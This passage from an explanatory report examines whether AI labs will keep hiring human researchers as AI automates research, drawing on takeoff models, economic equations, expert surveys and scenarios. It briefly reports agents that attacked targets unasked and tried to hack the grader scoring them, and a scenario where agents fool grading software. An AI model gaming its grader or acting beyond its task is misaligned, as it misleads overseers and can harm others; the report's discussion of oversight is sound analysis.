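While Amodei's geniuses could work for anyone, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner focused on AI workers inside an AI lab in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He argued that a lab needs to automate only AI research to set off very rapid progress, and that this is feasible because researchers do the job almost entirely on computers. He estimated that by around 2027 the available chips might run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred people at a leading lab. Onboarding would be easy because the lab could teach one copy and then duplicate it. Aschenbrenner expected limited compute to waste most of this labour, but he still thought that a decade of algorithmic progress might fit into a year or less.

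He also worried about the last 10% of the job, but for a different reason from Amodei's. He thought human researchers would remain a serious bottleneck until automation was nearly complete, and that the hardest tenth of their work might delay the takeoff by a couple of years. Amodei hopes the same tenth will keep people employed. Both describe a situation in which researchers are valuable to the lab because its research can't go faster than they do. The lab would then have good reason to hire more people who can do the remaining work, and an even better reason to automate it.

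Aschenbrenner is clearer than Amodei about who would be in charge. He expected the US government to take over the effort by 2027 or 2028, as it did with the atomic bomb, and to move a core team of a few hundred researchers to a secure site. Officials would then set the goals through a chain of command. If the team had 500 members, each would be responsible for the equivalent of 200,000 AI researchers, compared with 100 AI copies for each OpenBrain employee in September 2027.

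Nobody can manage 200,000 subordinates, and Aschenbrenner didn't expect people to understand most of what the AIs were doing. He hoped that somewhat weaker AIs, which people had good reason to trust, could help supervise and align the stronger ones. The few hundred people would mainly judge whether that trust was justified. He therefore forecast a roughly stable research headcount, with staff moving from doing research to deciding whether to believe the AIs' research.

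### Patel's copied managers

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei predicted that AI would let a single person create a billion-dollar company. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel's essay on fully automated firms, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), goes further and describes a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. He thinks people focus too much on how smart a single model will be and overlook the advantages of being digital. A company can copy its AIs, merge them or distil them into smaller, cheaper versions.

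Companies now have to choose from the people they can find and train. Welty, in *Bookmark*, quotes Patel's claim that AI firms can instead "optimize for whatever abilities are most valuable", however rare those are among humans. If one AI engineer turns out to be brilliant, the firm can run a million copies of it, and it spends its money on compute instead of hiring.

Patel applies the same idea to management, with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as his example. Pichai learns about his company from meetings, summaries and filtered reports, and he can't follow every product decision or customer conversation. Patel imagines an AI in Pichai's place that sends copies of itself throughout the company and then absorbs what they have learned. The amount of attention a leader has would no longer be fixed, because the firm could buy more. This would solve the problem OpenBrain's leaders have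 in AI 2027, where they depend on summaries that the AIs write for them.

Patel's firm works only if the leader is an AI, however. A human chief executive can't absorb the memories of a thousand copies, so a lab that automated everyone below the top would still have to wait for that person's decisions. Its investors might come to see the chief executive as the company's worst bottleneck. Patel's firm therefore coexists less stably with Amodei's picture than it first appears to, because Amodei's geniuses take tasks from somebody, and competition could push a company to automate that role too.

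In Patel's firm, the central AI sets the strategy and its copies manage the work, while the firm's growth or failure depends on the market. People could still be owners and customers, but by definition none would work there. The law would probably preserve a few positions for a while, since Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. A human board could keep the right to replace the AI leader, though it would have no human employees to tell it how the company was doing.

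Amodei worries that one person could direct the whole AI workforce. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he argued that ordinary corporate governance is probably inadequate for AI companies, and suggested that they publicly commit not to let any one person use large amounts of compute without accountability. A chief executive who needs the cooperation of thousands of employees can't easily do something that most of them find appalling. If agents do the work, employees no longer provide that check, even if they remain on the payroll.

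Copied managers also copy the leader's mistakes. In AI 2027, human researchers write a critical memo and somebody leaks it, which would be less likely in a firm where every manager is a version of the same mind. Good coordination also doesn't help when the goal is wrong. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, as Amodei describes it, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets without being asked to, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The owners of an automated firm would need a source other than its managers to learn about something like this. They could pay people to investigate, but those people would need enough skill to understand the agents' work and enough independence to report what they found.

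## Takeoff models and the human researcher

Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Patel all describe huge AI workforces, but none gives a rule for how much research a lab gets from a given number of people. Takeoff models have equations for this, in which research staff is a quantity that a forecaster can increase, hold fixed or replace with software.

### The law of motion

Many of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI:

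Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a lab can train an equally capable model with half the compute |
| Ȧ | How much A increases per unit of time |
| L | Research labour |
| λ | How well extra researchers add up: at 1, twice as many people make twice as much progress, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work |
| β | How quickly new ideas become harder to find as A rises |

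Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ / A^β. If β is above zero and a lab's staff stays constant, this rate falls as the lab's methods improve.

In the simplest case, λ and β both equal 1, so Ȧ = L. Suppose a fixed staff triples A in its first year, from 1 to 3. It adds another 2 in each later year, taking A to 5 and then 7, so annual growth falls from 200% to 67% and then 40%. To keep tripling A, the lab would have to triple its staff every year.

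Real labs have grown at roughly this pace. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They also cite estimates that headcount at Anthropic and OpenAI grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024. This doesn't prove that hiring caused the progress, since the labs' compute was growing quickly too. But if the equation is roughly right, a lab's progress will slow if it stops hiring, unless something else, such as AI labour, supplies the extra effort.

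### When AI takes over some of the tasks

Suppose a research project consists of tasks done one after another, and AI takes over the tasks that used to fill 80% of the researchers' time, doing them ten times as fast. A project that took 100 days now takes 20 days of human work and 8 days of AI work, so research goes 100 / 28, or about 3.6, times as fast. If the AI were infinitely fast, only the 20 days of human work would remain, and research would go five times as fast.

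*GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, separates the share of tasks that AI can do from the number of "digital workers" available to do them. The share matters more in this example. Doubling the AI's speed raises the speed-up from 3.6 times to 4.2 times, while extending AI to 90% of the old work at the original speed raises it to 5.3 times.

Like Anthropic's ratios of output to people, this arithmetic supports opposite staffing forecasts. With infinitely fast AI, a lab of 1,000 researchers can do five times as much research as before, or the same amount with 200 people. The outcome depends on how much research the lab wants and can pay for, and whether it has the chips to run the extra experiments.

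AI that is only ten times as fast leaves each researcher waiting for 8 days out of every 28. If researchers do nothing else while they wait, the lab needs 280 of its 1,000 people to match its old output. If they work on another project in that time, 200 are enough, and keeping all 1,000 gives the full fivefold gain in output. So a lab whose researchers run several agents at once can get more from the same AI than the speed of a single project suggests.

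The 80% in this example is a share of the hours that people would have worked without AI. Anthropic's figure for May 2026, that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code, is a share of code. Using that figure in the formula would probably overestimate both the speed-up and the number of people the lab could do without, because coding is only part of research and agents may write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

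As AI takes over more tasks, the remaining ones get more human attention. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that once AI can do 95% of the tasks, researchers will crowd onto the last 5%, which will then get 20 times as much effort as before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) builds this crowding into the law of motion:

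S′ = (L / (1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

Here S is algorithmic efficiency, S′ is its rate of increase, C is compute and f is the share of tasks that AI does. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets L / (1−f) of human labour. AI labour doesn't appear in the equation, because METR assumes that people are slower and therefore always limit how fast the work goes.

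In this formula, automation can make up for lost staff. A lab with 1,000 researchers and 80% automation has 1,000 / 0.2 = 5,000 units of labour on each remaining task. A lab with 500 researchers and 90% automation also has 5,000. A lab that moved from 80% to 90% automation could therefore lose half its staff and, with the same compute and methods, progress at the same rate. METR doesn't forecast such a loss, because it enters L as a series of numbers chosen in advance.

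The crowding argument also assumes that researchers are interchangeable. In a lab of 1,000, the last 5% of the work used to occupy the equivalent of 50 people. If all 1,000 can do that work, the effort on it rises 20-fold. But the last tasks may well require research taste, and perhaps only 200 of the 1,000 are good at them. Then the effort rises only fourfold, and the other 800 could leave without slowing the lab down. This resembles OpenBrain's position in June 2027, when most of the staff have nothing useful to do and a few researchers are badly overworked.

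### When the researchers are software

METR's formula stops working when AI does everything, because 1−f is then zero. At that point forecasters have to replace human labour in the equation with AI labour.

If the compute needed to run a model falls at the same rate as the compute needed to train one, doubling A lets a lab run twice as many copies on the same chips. Research labour then grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for L makes the growth rate A^λ / A^β, or A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, growth keeps accelerating even though the lab hires nobody and buys no chips. If λ is smaller, growth slows because ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce expands.

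Eth and Davidson express this as a single number, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. It corresponds roughly to λ / β, so the tipping point is r = 1. They illustrate it with AIs that each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so a single AI needs two months. Two AIs then work on the second doubling. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress is slowing down. If it takes three, they need a month and a half, and progress is accelerating.

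Software progress can be rapid at first even if it is slowing down. If software doubles in a month when full automation arrives, and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings improve software roughly 30-fold in under a year, which leaves a lab little time to rethink its researchers' roles.

Nobody has measured r for AI researchers, so Eth and Davidson estimate it from human researchers. They compare the speed of past software progress with the growth in the number of people doing the research, and conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1. Their forecast for labs that no longer need human researchers therefore depends on how fast the field hired them in the past. The estimate would be too high if some of the progress came from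 growth in compute.

Eth and Davidson guess that hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do some kind of AI software research, based partly on a total attendance of 63,000 at 14 conferences in 2023. They expect fully automated research to add the equivalent of millions of top researchers. But they also consider a slower start, in which the AI must run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, about as many people as a large lab employs. During that period an employee could still add a noticeable amount of labour, even though the AI could in principle do every task.

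*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) studies the same period in more detail, including how much research speeds up at the start and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. It doesn't model partial automation, so its forecast leaves out the years that matter most for staffing, when people do a shrinking share of the work.

Commentators sometimes describe growth in L as if it were hiring. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective "workforces" of the leading American labs will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Nearly all of these workers would be agents rather than employees.

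### Partial automation and research taste

Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* covers the years of partial automation. As AI Futures Project describes it, Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) would take AI from doing 20% of the tasks to doing all of them. The wider this gap is, the longer people keep some of the work. But much hardware research happens at chip companies, so Davidson's model covers the workforce of a whole field rather than that of one lab.

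In the takeoff forecast behind AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long a fixed population of human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI or extra training compute. They then shortened that time using a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up research. For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, they gave a 15% chance that the coder would already qualify as the researcher. Otherwise, their median for the human-only time was four years. Four years of work takes nearly ten months at a multiplier of 5 and about two months at a multiplier of 25. The multiplier rises from 5 to 25 between these two milestones, and their simulation gave a median of about four months.

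They calculated how long people alone would take to reach the next step using a version of the law of motion in which each doubling of the total research ever done improves AI by the same factor. They assumed that people would have done about 10 years of research, at 2025 rates, by the time AI matched the lab's median researcher, and that matching the best would take 5 more. That increases the total by a factor of 1.5. On their scale, a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, which would take people another 19 years.

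The result is sensitive to the guesses behind it. If going from the median researcher to the best one took 10 years instead of 5, the calculation would give 60 years instead of 19. For the last step, to artificial superintelligence, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The fixed human staff is only a unit for measuring how hard each step is, and nobody expects such a staff to do this work.

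Their guess that coding 100 times as fast makes research about five times as fast also shows what a fixed list of tasks can miss. By the formula for the 100-day project, that would be true only if coding used to take 81% of the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead reached 5 by guessing how a lab would reorganize its work:

| Change | Guessed speed-up |
|---|---|
| Giving all the compute to the most important project for a while | 1.5 to 3 |
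| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Losing the variety of a human team | 0.8 to 1 |

Together these give a speed-up of about 5.8, which they rounded down to 5. All these numbers are guesses, but it seems right that when coding takes almost no effort, managers will change which experiments they run, and the human share of the old work may no longer be a good guide to that of the new work.

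In December 2025 AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a model that treats coding and research taste as separate skills. Its "Automated Coder" can do the work of a lab's entire coding staff. Its superhuman AI researcher also matches the taste of the best human researcher, which makes all human researchers "obsolete". AI Futures Project allows the Automated Coder 5% of the lab's compute and the superhuman researcher 1% for its research judgment, because people currently spend more labour on coding than on choosing experiments.

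A lab could reach either milestone without anyone leaving. An AI counts as an Automated Coder if it could, on its own in a present-day lab, match human coders who work without AI. A lab with such an AI might still be faster if its human coders stayed and worked alongside it.

The new model includes a projection of how the leading lab's human workforce will grow. AI Futures Project lowered its projections for both workforce and compute, and together these changes moved the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder back by about a year. This is one of the few estimates of how much hiring affects a takeoff forecast, although it doesn't separate the effect of fewer people from that of less compute.

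A further two years came mainly from correcting how the old timelines model treated AI's help with research. The model had assumed that if AI made research twice as fast, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, which ignores β in the law of motion. The forecasters hadn't realized they were assuming this. They also cut their estimates of how much the AIs before the superhuman coder would help.

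Once AI does all of the research, the speed at which the model's AIs improve depends largely on research taste. AI Futures Project estimates the effect of taste from three things: how much more a top researcher's choice of experiment is worth than a median researcher's, how quickly AI moves through that range, and how fast ideas get harder to find. The model thus measures AI against existing staff. With median values and no help from better coding or more compute, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster instead. A correction in January 2026 made the forecast takeoff slightly slower.

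The delay between the end of human coding and the end of human research matters most for staff. Lifland thinks there is a 60% chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within three years, compared with 43% in the model's own output. AI would overtake the best human researchers before reaching superintelligence, so if Lifland is right, researchers probably have less than three years after coders lose their advantage, though there is a substantial chance that they have much longer.

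Davidson and Houlden's model converts every improvement in AI into an equivalent number of extra workers. Kokotajlo and Lifland's new model measures improvement differently, as their group, the AI Futures Project, considers research taste a more natural unit. The choice of unit affects how useful people appear alongside AI. A person with exceptional taste could still improve the output of an AI workforce equivalent to many average researchers by choosing what it works on, but would have much less to add if the AIs had exceptional taste themselves.

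### Could a lab stop hiring?

Cunningham and colleagues define "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute. So their central question, whether a lab could freeze both its hiring and its compute and still keep accelerating, is close to a staffing question.

They answer it with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. The lab passes the test if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

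- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
- the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI
- the extra capability that comes from better algorithms

They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which gives a return to research of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and put the third number at 6.5, meaning that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score. The next tripling takes three times the effort, so a 7-point gain has to triple research effort for AI to replace the growth in people and chips. That is about 15% more effort per point.

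The actual gain seems to be smaller than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

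On these numbers, a lab that froze both its staff and its compute would gradually slow down. It could freeze only its staff without slowing down if it bought enough extra compute and compute could replace people.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact rate of hiring. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If salaries also make up a third of all research spending, and headcount has doubled each year instead of tripling, then the labs made the same progress with less effort. The threshold would drop from about 15% to between 13% and 14%, which is still above the gain of 9%.

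The growth of AI labour could matter more. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If this growth counts as a large increase in research effort, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%. Cunningham and colleagues left AI labour out because they don't know how much the labs spend on it.

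The 9% is also an average over a period when the models were becoming more useful, so the latest gains may be larger. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be real but short. Cunningham and colleagues consider AI that improves only one of two processes that a model needs. If the total compute required is the sum of what each process uses, eliminating one process's share leaves the other's unchanged, just as infinitely fast AI left 20 days of human work in the 100-day project. Progress surges, then slows to the speed at which people can improve the second process. During the surge, the researchers who work on that second process would look slow and expensive compared with the agents, but a lab that dismissed them would soon need them again.

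Managers may not notice when their lab passes the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a similar test, a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of AI's feedback on research with the rate at which progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. The number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be fast when it hasn't. A lab could therefore still be hiring researchers to keep up its growth after AI became able to sustain that growth without them.

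### From research effort to headcount

None of these models produces a headcount as its result:

| Model | Role of headcount |
|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 report | Input: people do the tasks that AI can't do yet, across the whole field |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Input: a fixed human staff measures the difficulty of each step |
| Eth and Davidson | Input to the estimate of r, absent after full automation |
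| AI Futures Project | Input: a projection for the leading lab |
| METR | Input: a series of numbers chosen in advance |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Input: its growth rate helps to set the threshold |
| *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* | Absent |

Cunningham and colleagues also have a version of their model in which better AI raises a lab's revenue and the lab spends it on chips and data for research, but not on hiring. They call research automatable once AI can make advances at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. But they note that labs might not automate it even then, because regulation or slow adoption could keep people in their jobs. They leave for future work how a lab decides which tasks to automate.

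The paper contains a way to estimate spending on staff from how research effort responds to its inputs. If a lab spends its research budget efficiently, the share that goes to each input equals that input's elasticity. So if salaries take a third of the budget, 1% more researchers should raise research effort by about a third of a percent. If agents take over so much of the work that 1% more researchers adds only 0.1% to research effort, the lab should spend a tenth of its budget on salaries.

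The effect on payroll depends on the lab's budget. If the budget stays the same, the salary bill falls by 70%. If the budget triples in the meantime, the bill falls by only 10%, and if it quadruples, the bill rises by 20%. An AI boom could therefore keep spending on researchers roughly constant while their share of the work falls sharply. Headcount could still fall, because the researchers who remain valuable may be the few with the best research taste, and rival labs will bid for them. If average pay doubles, the same salary bill covers half as many people.

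## Forecasts in which people stay necessary

A growing research budget can keep researchers on the payroll while their share of the work shrinks, but only if they still provide something the lab can't get more cheaply from agents. The best-known argument that they will is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI's eventual effects to those of the industrial revolution, but they expect AI's effects to take decades and people to stay in control.

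### Slow adoption and the work around the code

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) divides the spread of AI into four stages. Models improve, companies turn them into products such as coding agents, early users experiment, and whole industries reorganize their work. When electricity arrived, factory owners first replaced steam power with it and gained little. It took them 40 years to learn that they could send power wherever they needed it and rebuild the factory around the assembly line. Narayanan thinks that even software companies have barely begun to reorganize around AI.

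This argument is weaker for a frontier lab than for a bank or a hospital. Labs don't need a regulator's approval to use an agent in their own research, and they already have data on how that research works. Toner and colleagues add that lab researchers know their models well enough to give them suitable tasks, and that they naturally develop and test new models on their own kind of work. A lab might therefore reorganize in a few years.

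Unreliable agents are a problem for labs too. Narayanan's team tested models that three frontier companies released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 tasks out of 100, which leaves 30 for people. If it instead fails unpredictably, someone has to check all 100.

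He also argues that coding was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, testing and maintaining it, and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, a team would work 1.5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess of a fivefold speedup for AI research is higher partly because it includes changes to the experiments. Coding probably also takes up more of a research project than of a commercial software project.

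In his World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that most human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. In the keynote he compares this to the move from rowing boats to ships. Rowers steered as they rowed, but once engines moved the ship, steering and navigation became specialized jobs. He expects AI researchers to spend less time building systems and more time evaluating them, and suggests that perhaps half the papers at a conference should be about evaluation, though he says he is "just throwing a number out there."

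Narayanan says the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, breaks the pattern. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that he and Kapoor reject fast takeoff and therefore see no need to look further ahead. But to judge the future of their own jobs, a lab's researchers would mainly want to know whether a fast takeoff will happen.

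In his keynote, Narayanan thinks a lab could soon claim that its AI had built a successor, but this might only mean that the AI tried many small changes and kept the ones that worked. He thinks replacing the lab's researchers would be much harder, and labs also use ideas from hundreds of thousands of researchers elsewhere. He expects AI to improve quickly on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as making a model faster, but thinks it has a long way to go in creativity. He says his explanations for this gap are hypotheses that need testing.

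### Cheaper research and the demand for researchers

Narayanan argues that when workers become more productive, demand for their work tends to grow. He calls the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work the "lump-of-labor fallacy". Since machine code, several generations of tools have each made programmers almost ten times as productive, and by his rough figure software employment has grown 10,000-fold. The number of radiologists has grown despite predictions that AI would replace them, and the number of translators has stayed about the same although AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago.

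Translation is an easy case because most of its cost is labour, so automation makes it much cheaper and customers buy more. AI research also needs a lot of compute. Suppose salaries are a third of a lab's research costs, and AI cuts the human work in each project by 80% at negligible cost. Each project then costs 73% as much as before. To keep all its researchers busy, the lab has to run five times as many projects, which takes nearly 3.7 times the old budget. A lab whose budget triples every year would reach that in about 14 months, but a lab with a flat budget could afford only 36% more projects and would have work for about a quarter of its researchers.

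The argument also requires that some valuable task remain that people do more cost-effectively than AI, or that only people are allowed to do. This condition is implicit in the argument's historical examples. Without such a task, more demand for research would increase demand for chips and AI agents but not for researchers. Amodei's point that the last 10% of a job expands to fill everyone's time depends on the same condition.

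People plausibly do some research tasks better than AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and that it takes a long time to find out whether a new algorithm improved a model. Narayanan points to evaluation, because each new ability creates a need to test AI in law, journalism and other fields, and he thinks this work resists automation. But labs have already automated some evaluation. Toner and colleagues describe "LLM-as-a-judge", in which a language model makes assessments that used to need a person. Labs use it at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions. People might still decide what a good result is, but that probably takes fewer of them than grading did.

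Tasks can also stay human because somebody insists on it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that governments may require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. Automation could reduce the need for researchers while increasing the need for people to oversee the work. Narayanan opposes automated peer review because it would let AI systems control the direction of research, and he thinks a future in which AIs own and run companies would be dystopian even if the AIs were aligned. These are reasons to keep people in charge, but they don't show that labs will do so. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push labs to automate as fast as they can, even if the labs dislike the effects.

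Neither kind of task guarantees many jobs. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), the economists Autor and Thompson explain that the effects of automation depend on which tasks it removes as well as how many. If it removes the simpler parts of an occupation, the remaining work demands more expertise, so less expert workers drop out and wages rise for the others. If it removes the most complex parts, more people can do the remaining work, and wages tend to fall. A lab that automates coding and leaves research taste to people fits the first pattern, so it could need its best researchers more than before and still employ far fewer researchers overall.

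### What experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey from November and December 2025. The panel included AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. These are the median expert's answers to four of the questions:

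| Question | Level at the time | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new hires at 15 top tech companies with at most a year's experience | 7% | 7.8% in 2040 |
| Company value per employee at top AI companies | $14.2 million | $20 million in 2030, $32 million in 2040 |
| Year by which three companies with five or fewer full-time employees are each worth at least $10 billion | – | 50% chance by the end of 2032 |
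| Best AI score on a set of hard programming problems | – | 14% in 2026, 33% in 2030 |

The value per employee is the closest of these to a forecast of lab headcount. It rises by about 40% in five years, so a company that tripled in value over that time would more than double its staff. This looks much more like the future Narayanan describes than one in which a few people direct many AI agents. But the ratio also changes with investor sentiment. For 2026 alone, the median expert gave a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more. The $21 million figure is higher than the median forecast for 2030.

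Forecasters expect the share of hires who are junior to be about half of the 15% it was in 2019 and 2023. One forecaster thought companies would use contractors and AI tools in place of beginners, while others attributed the drop to the wider economy. The question covers large tech companies in general. A small share of a growing number of hires could also still be a lot of people.

The panel underestimated progress in programming. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, a score the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress, as experts had in its earlier study of three other benchmarks. One reader replied that 33% meant only five problems out of 15. The panel could also still be right about jobs, since Narayanan argues that better scores don't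 quickly replace people. Even so, the panel's error about 2026 is a reason to trust its forecasts for 2040 less.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The definition requires AI to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a lab could automate its own research long before then.

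An earlier pilot survey by METR and the institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters more directly about the speed of research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the forecasters gave only an 18% chance that six years' worth of progress would happen in two, even if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. They apparently expected something else to slow the work, though not necessarily a shortage of people.

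In 2024, Owen interviewed eight researchers, who predicted how their own work would change over the next five years. Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only modest help, and one participant considered a productivity gain of 20–50% extremely optimistic. The remaining four were in between. Claude now writes much of Anthropic's code, so the two optimists' predictions about coding look the most accurate.

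The interviewees were better at predicting the order of events than the dates. All eight expected engineering to drive automation, and they named unreliability, open-ended planning and novelty among the main obstacles. Narayanan still cited reliability and creativity in 2026. If those obstacles are as hard to overcome as he thinks, the speed at which AI took over coding is a poor guide to how quickly it will take over the rest of research.

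### A lab on a plateau

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In "The Plateau", labs run out of high-quality data, and agents learn to fool the software that grades them. In 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, bets on one last training run with five times the compute used for any public model.

The scenario has two endings, and neither gives a headcount. In "A Bright Winter", the new agent is only slightly better, AI stocks plunge, and many start-ups close or turn to consulting. AI still can't replace researchers, but many would probably lose their jobs because investors no longer want to pay for so much research.

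In "Decentralised Mayhem", FrontierAI's training run succeeds, and rivals poach its researchers to learn how. Four months later, a competitor has a model about as good. Researchers here are valuable for what they know as well as for the work they do, so a lab might pay a lot to keep them away from its rivals even if agents could do that work.

A lab would have better reasons to expand in "Big AI", another scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*. In this scenario, agents greatly increase productivity but aren't fully reliable, so people remain "essential partners". A few American companies dominate the market. They would have plenty of revenue and would still need people to check the agents' work, so their staff could well grow.

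### How long a human task lasts

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, can accept that people still do things AI can't while doubting that this will last. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will start to improve itself recursively within 2 to 10 years, which would make today's judgments about its limits irrelevant. Both sides describe this disagreement in a joint Asterisk article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

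Labs are under constant pressure to train their models on whatever work is left to people. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that anyone serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research, and has little reason to automate anything else except to raise or earn money. Agents can help build the training material. Toner and colleagues report that one lab employee used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers, reports that researchers at top AI companies worry more about automating their own job than about automating any other.

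If each new human task lasts only months, the demand argument mostly fails for new hires. Suppose a lab takes four months to recruit someone and another three to train them, and AI takes over the task nine months after the task appears. The lab gets two months of useful work from the new hire. Hiring would make sense if the task lasted five years, but for such short tasks the lab would do better to move existing employees from one to the next. Headcount could then stay level while the jobs kept changing.

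But the labs' focus on automating research also supports the slower forecast, because they have probably already made most of the easy gains. If people at a lab still do a task after several years of this effort, it is more likely to be hard to automate than a task in most other professions, where nobody may have tried. It is also difficult to train an AI on a task when nobody can score the result quickly, and Narayanan says this about creativity and judgment.

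Toner and colleagues warn that evidence may not settle this question, because both camps can explain away results that count against their view. A believer in fast progress can blame poor software tools when AI struggles with a simple task, and expect a sudden improvement. If AI takes over many tasks, a sceptic can say that they were unusually easy to define and check. Headcount changes slowly, so it doesn't help much either.

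It would be more useful to see whether new human tasks keep appearing, which Toner and colleagues suggest as a sign that researchers will continue to have a place. Epoch AI has made a start with a list of more than sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. As the ratings rise, a steady supply of new tasks rated near zero would mean that people are finding new ways to be useful, while a lack of them would make the fast forecast look more likely. The tasks would have to be specific, because a vague one such as "decide what matters" could stay on the list forever, even if it came to take only an hour a week.

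Narayanan's team is trying to test judgment directly. The researchers give agents a few thousand dollars and a fairly open-ended research problem that people have spent months on but not yet published work about. Those people then judge the agents' answer. If they regularly preferred the agents' choice of experiments to their own, Narayanan's case for needing human researchers would be much weaker.

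The best evidence would be the time between a task becoming the main bottleneck in a lab's research and agents being able to do it without help, which the lab could record. If that took two years for debugging, one year for designing experiments and six months for choosing research directions, even the hardest human work would offer little job security. If the intervals grew longer as the tasks became more open-ended, the lab would have good reason to keep hiring people who do them well.

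## Whether people or compute limit research

A lab has reason to hire people for tasks that agents can't do only if more work on those tasks would speed up research. If every team is already waiting for chips, adding a good researcher or a thousand agents would mostly lengthen the wait. The value of an extra worker, human or AI, therefore depends on how well labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

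### What an extra researcher adds

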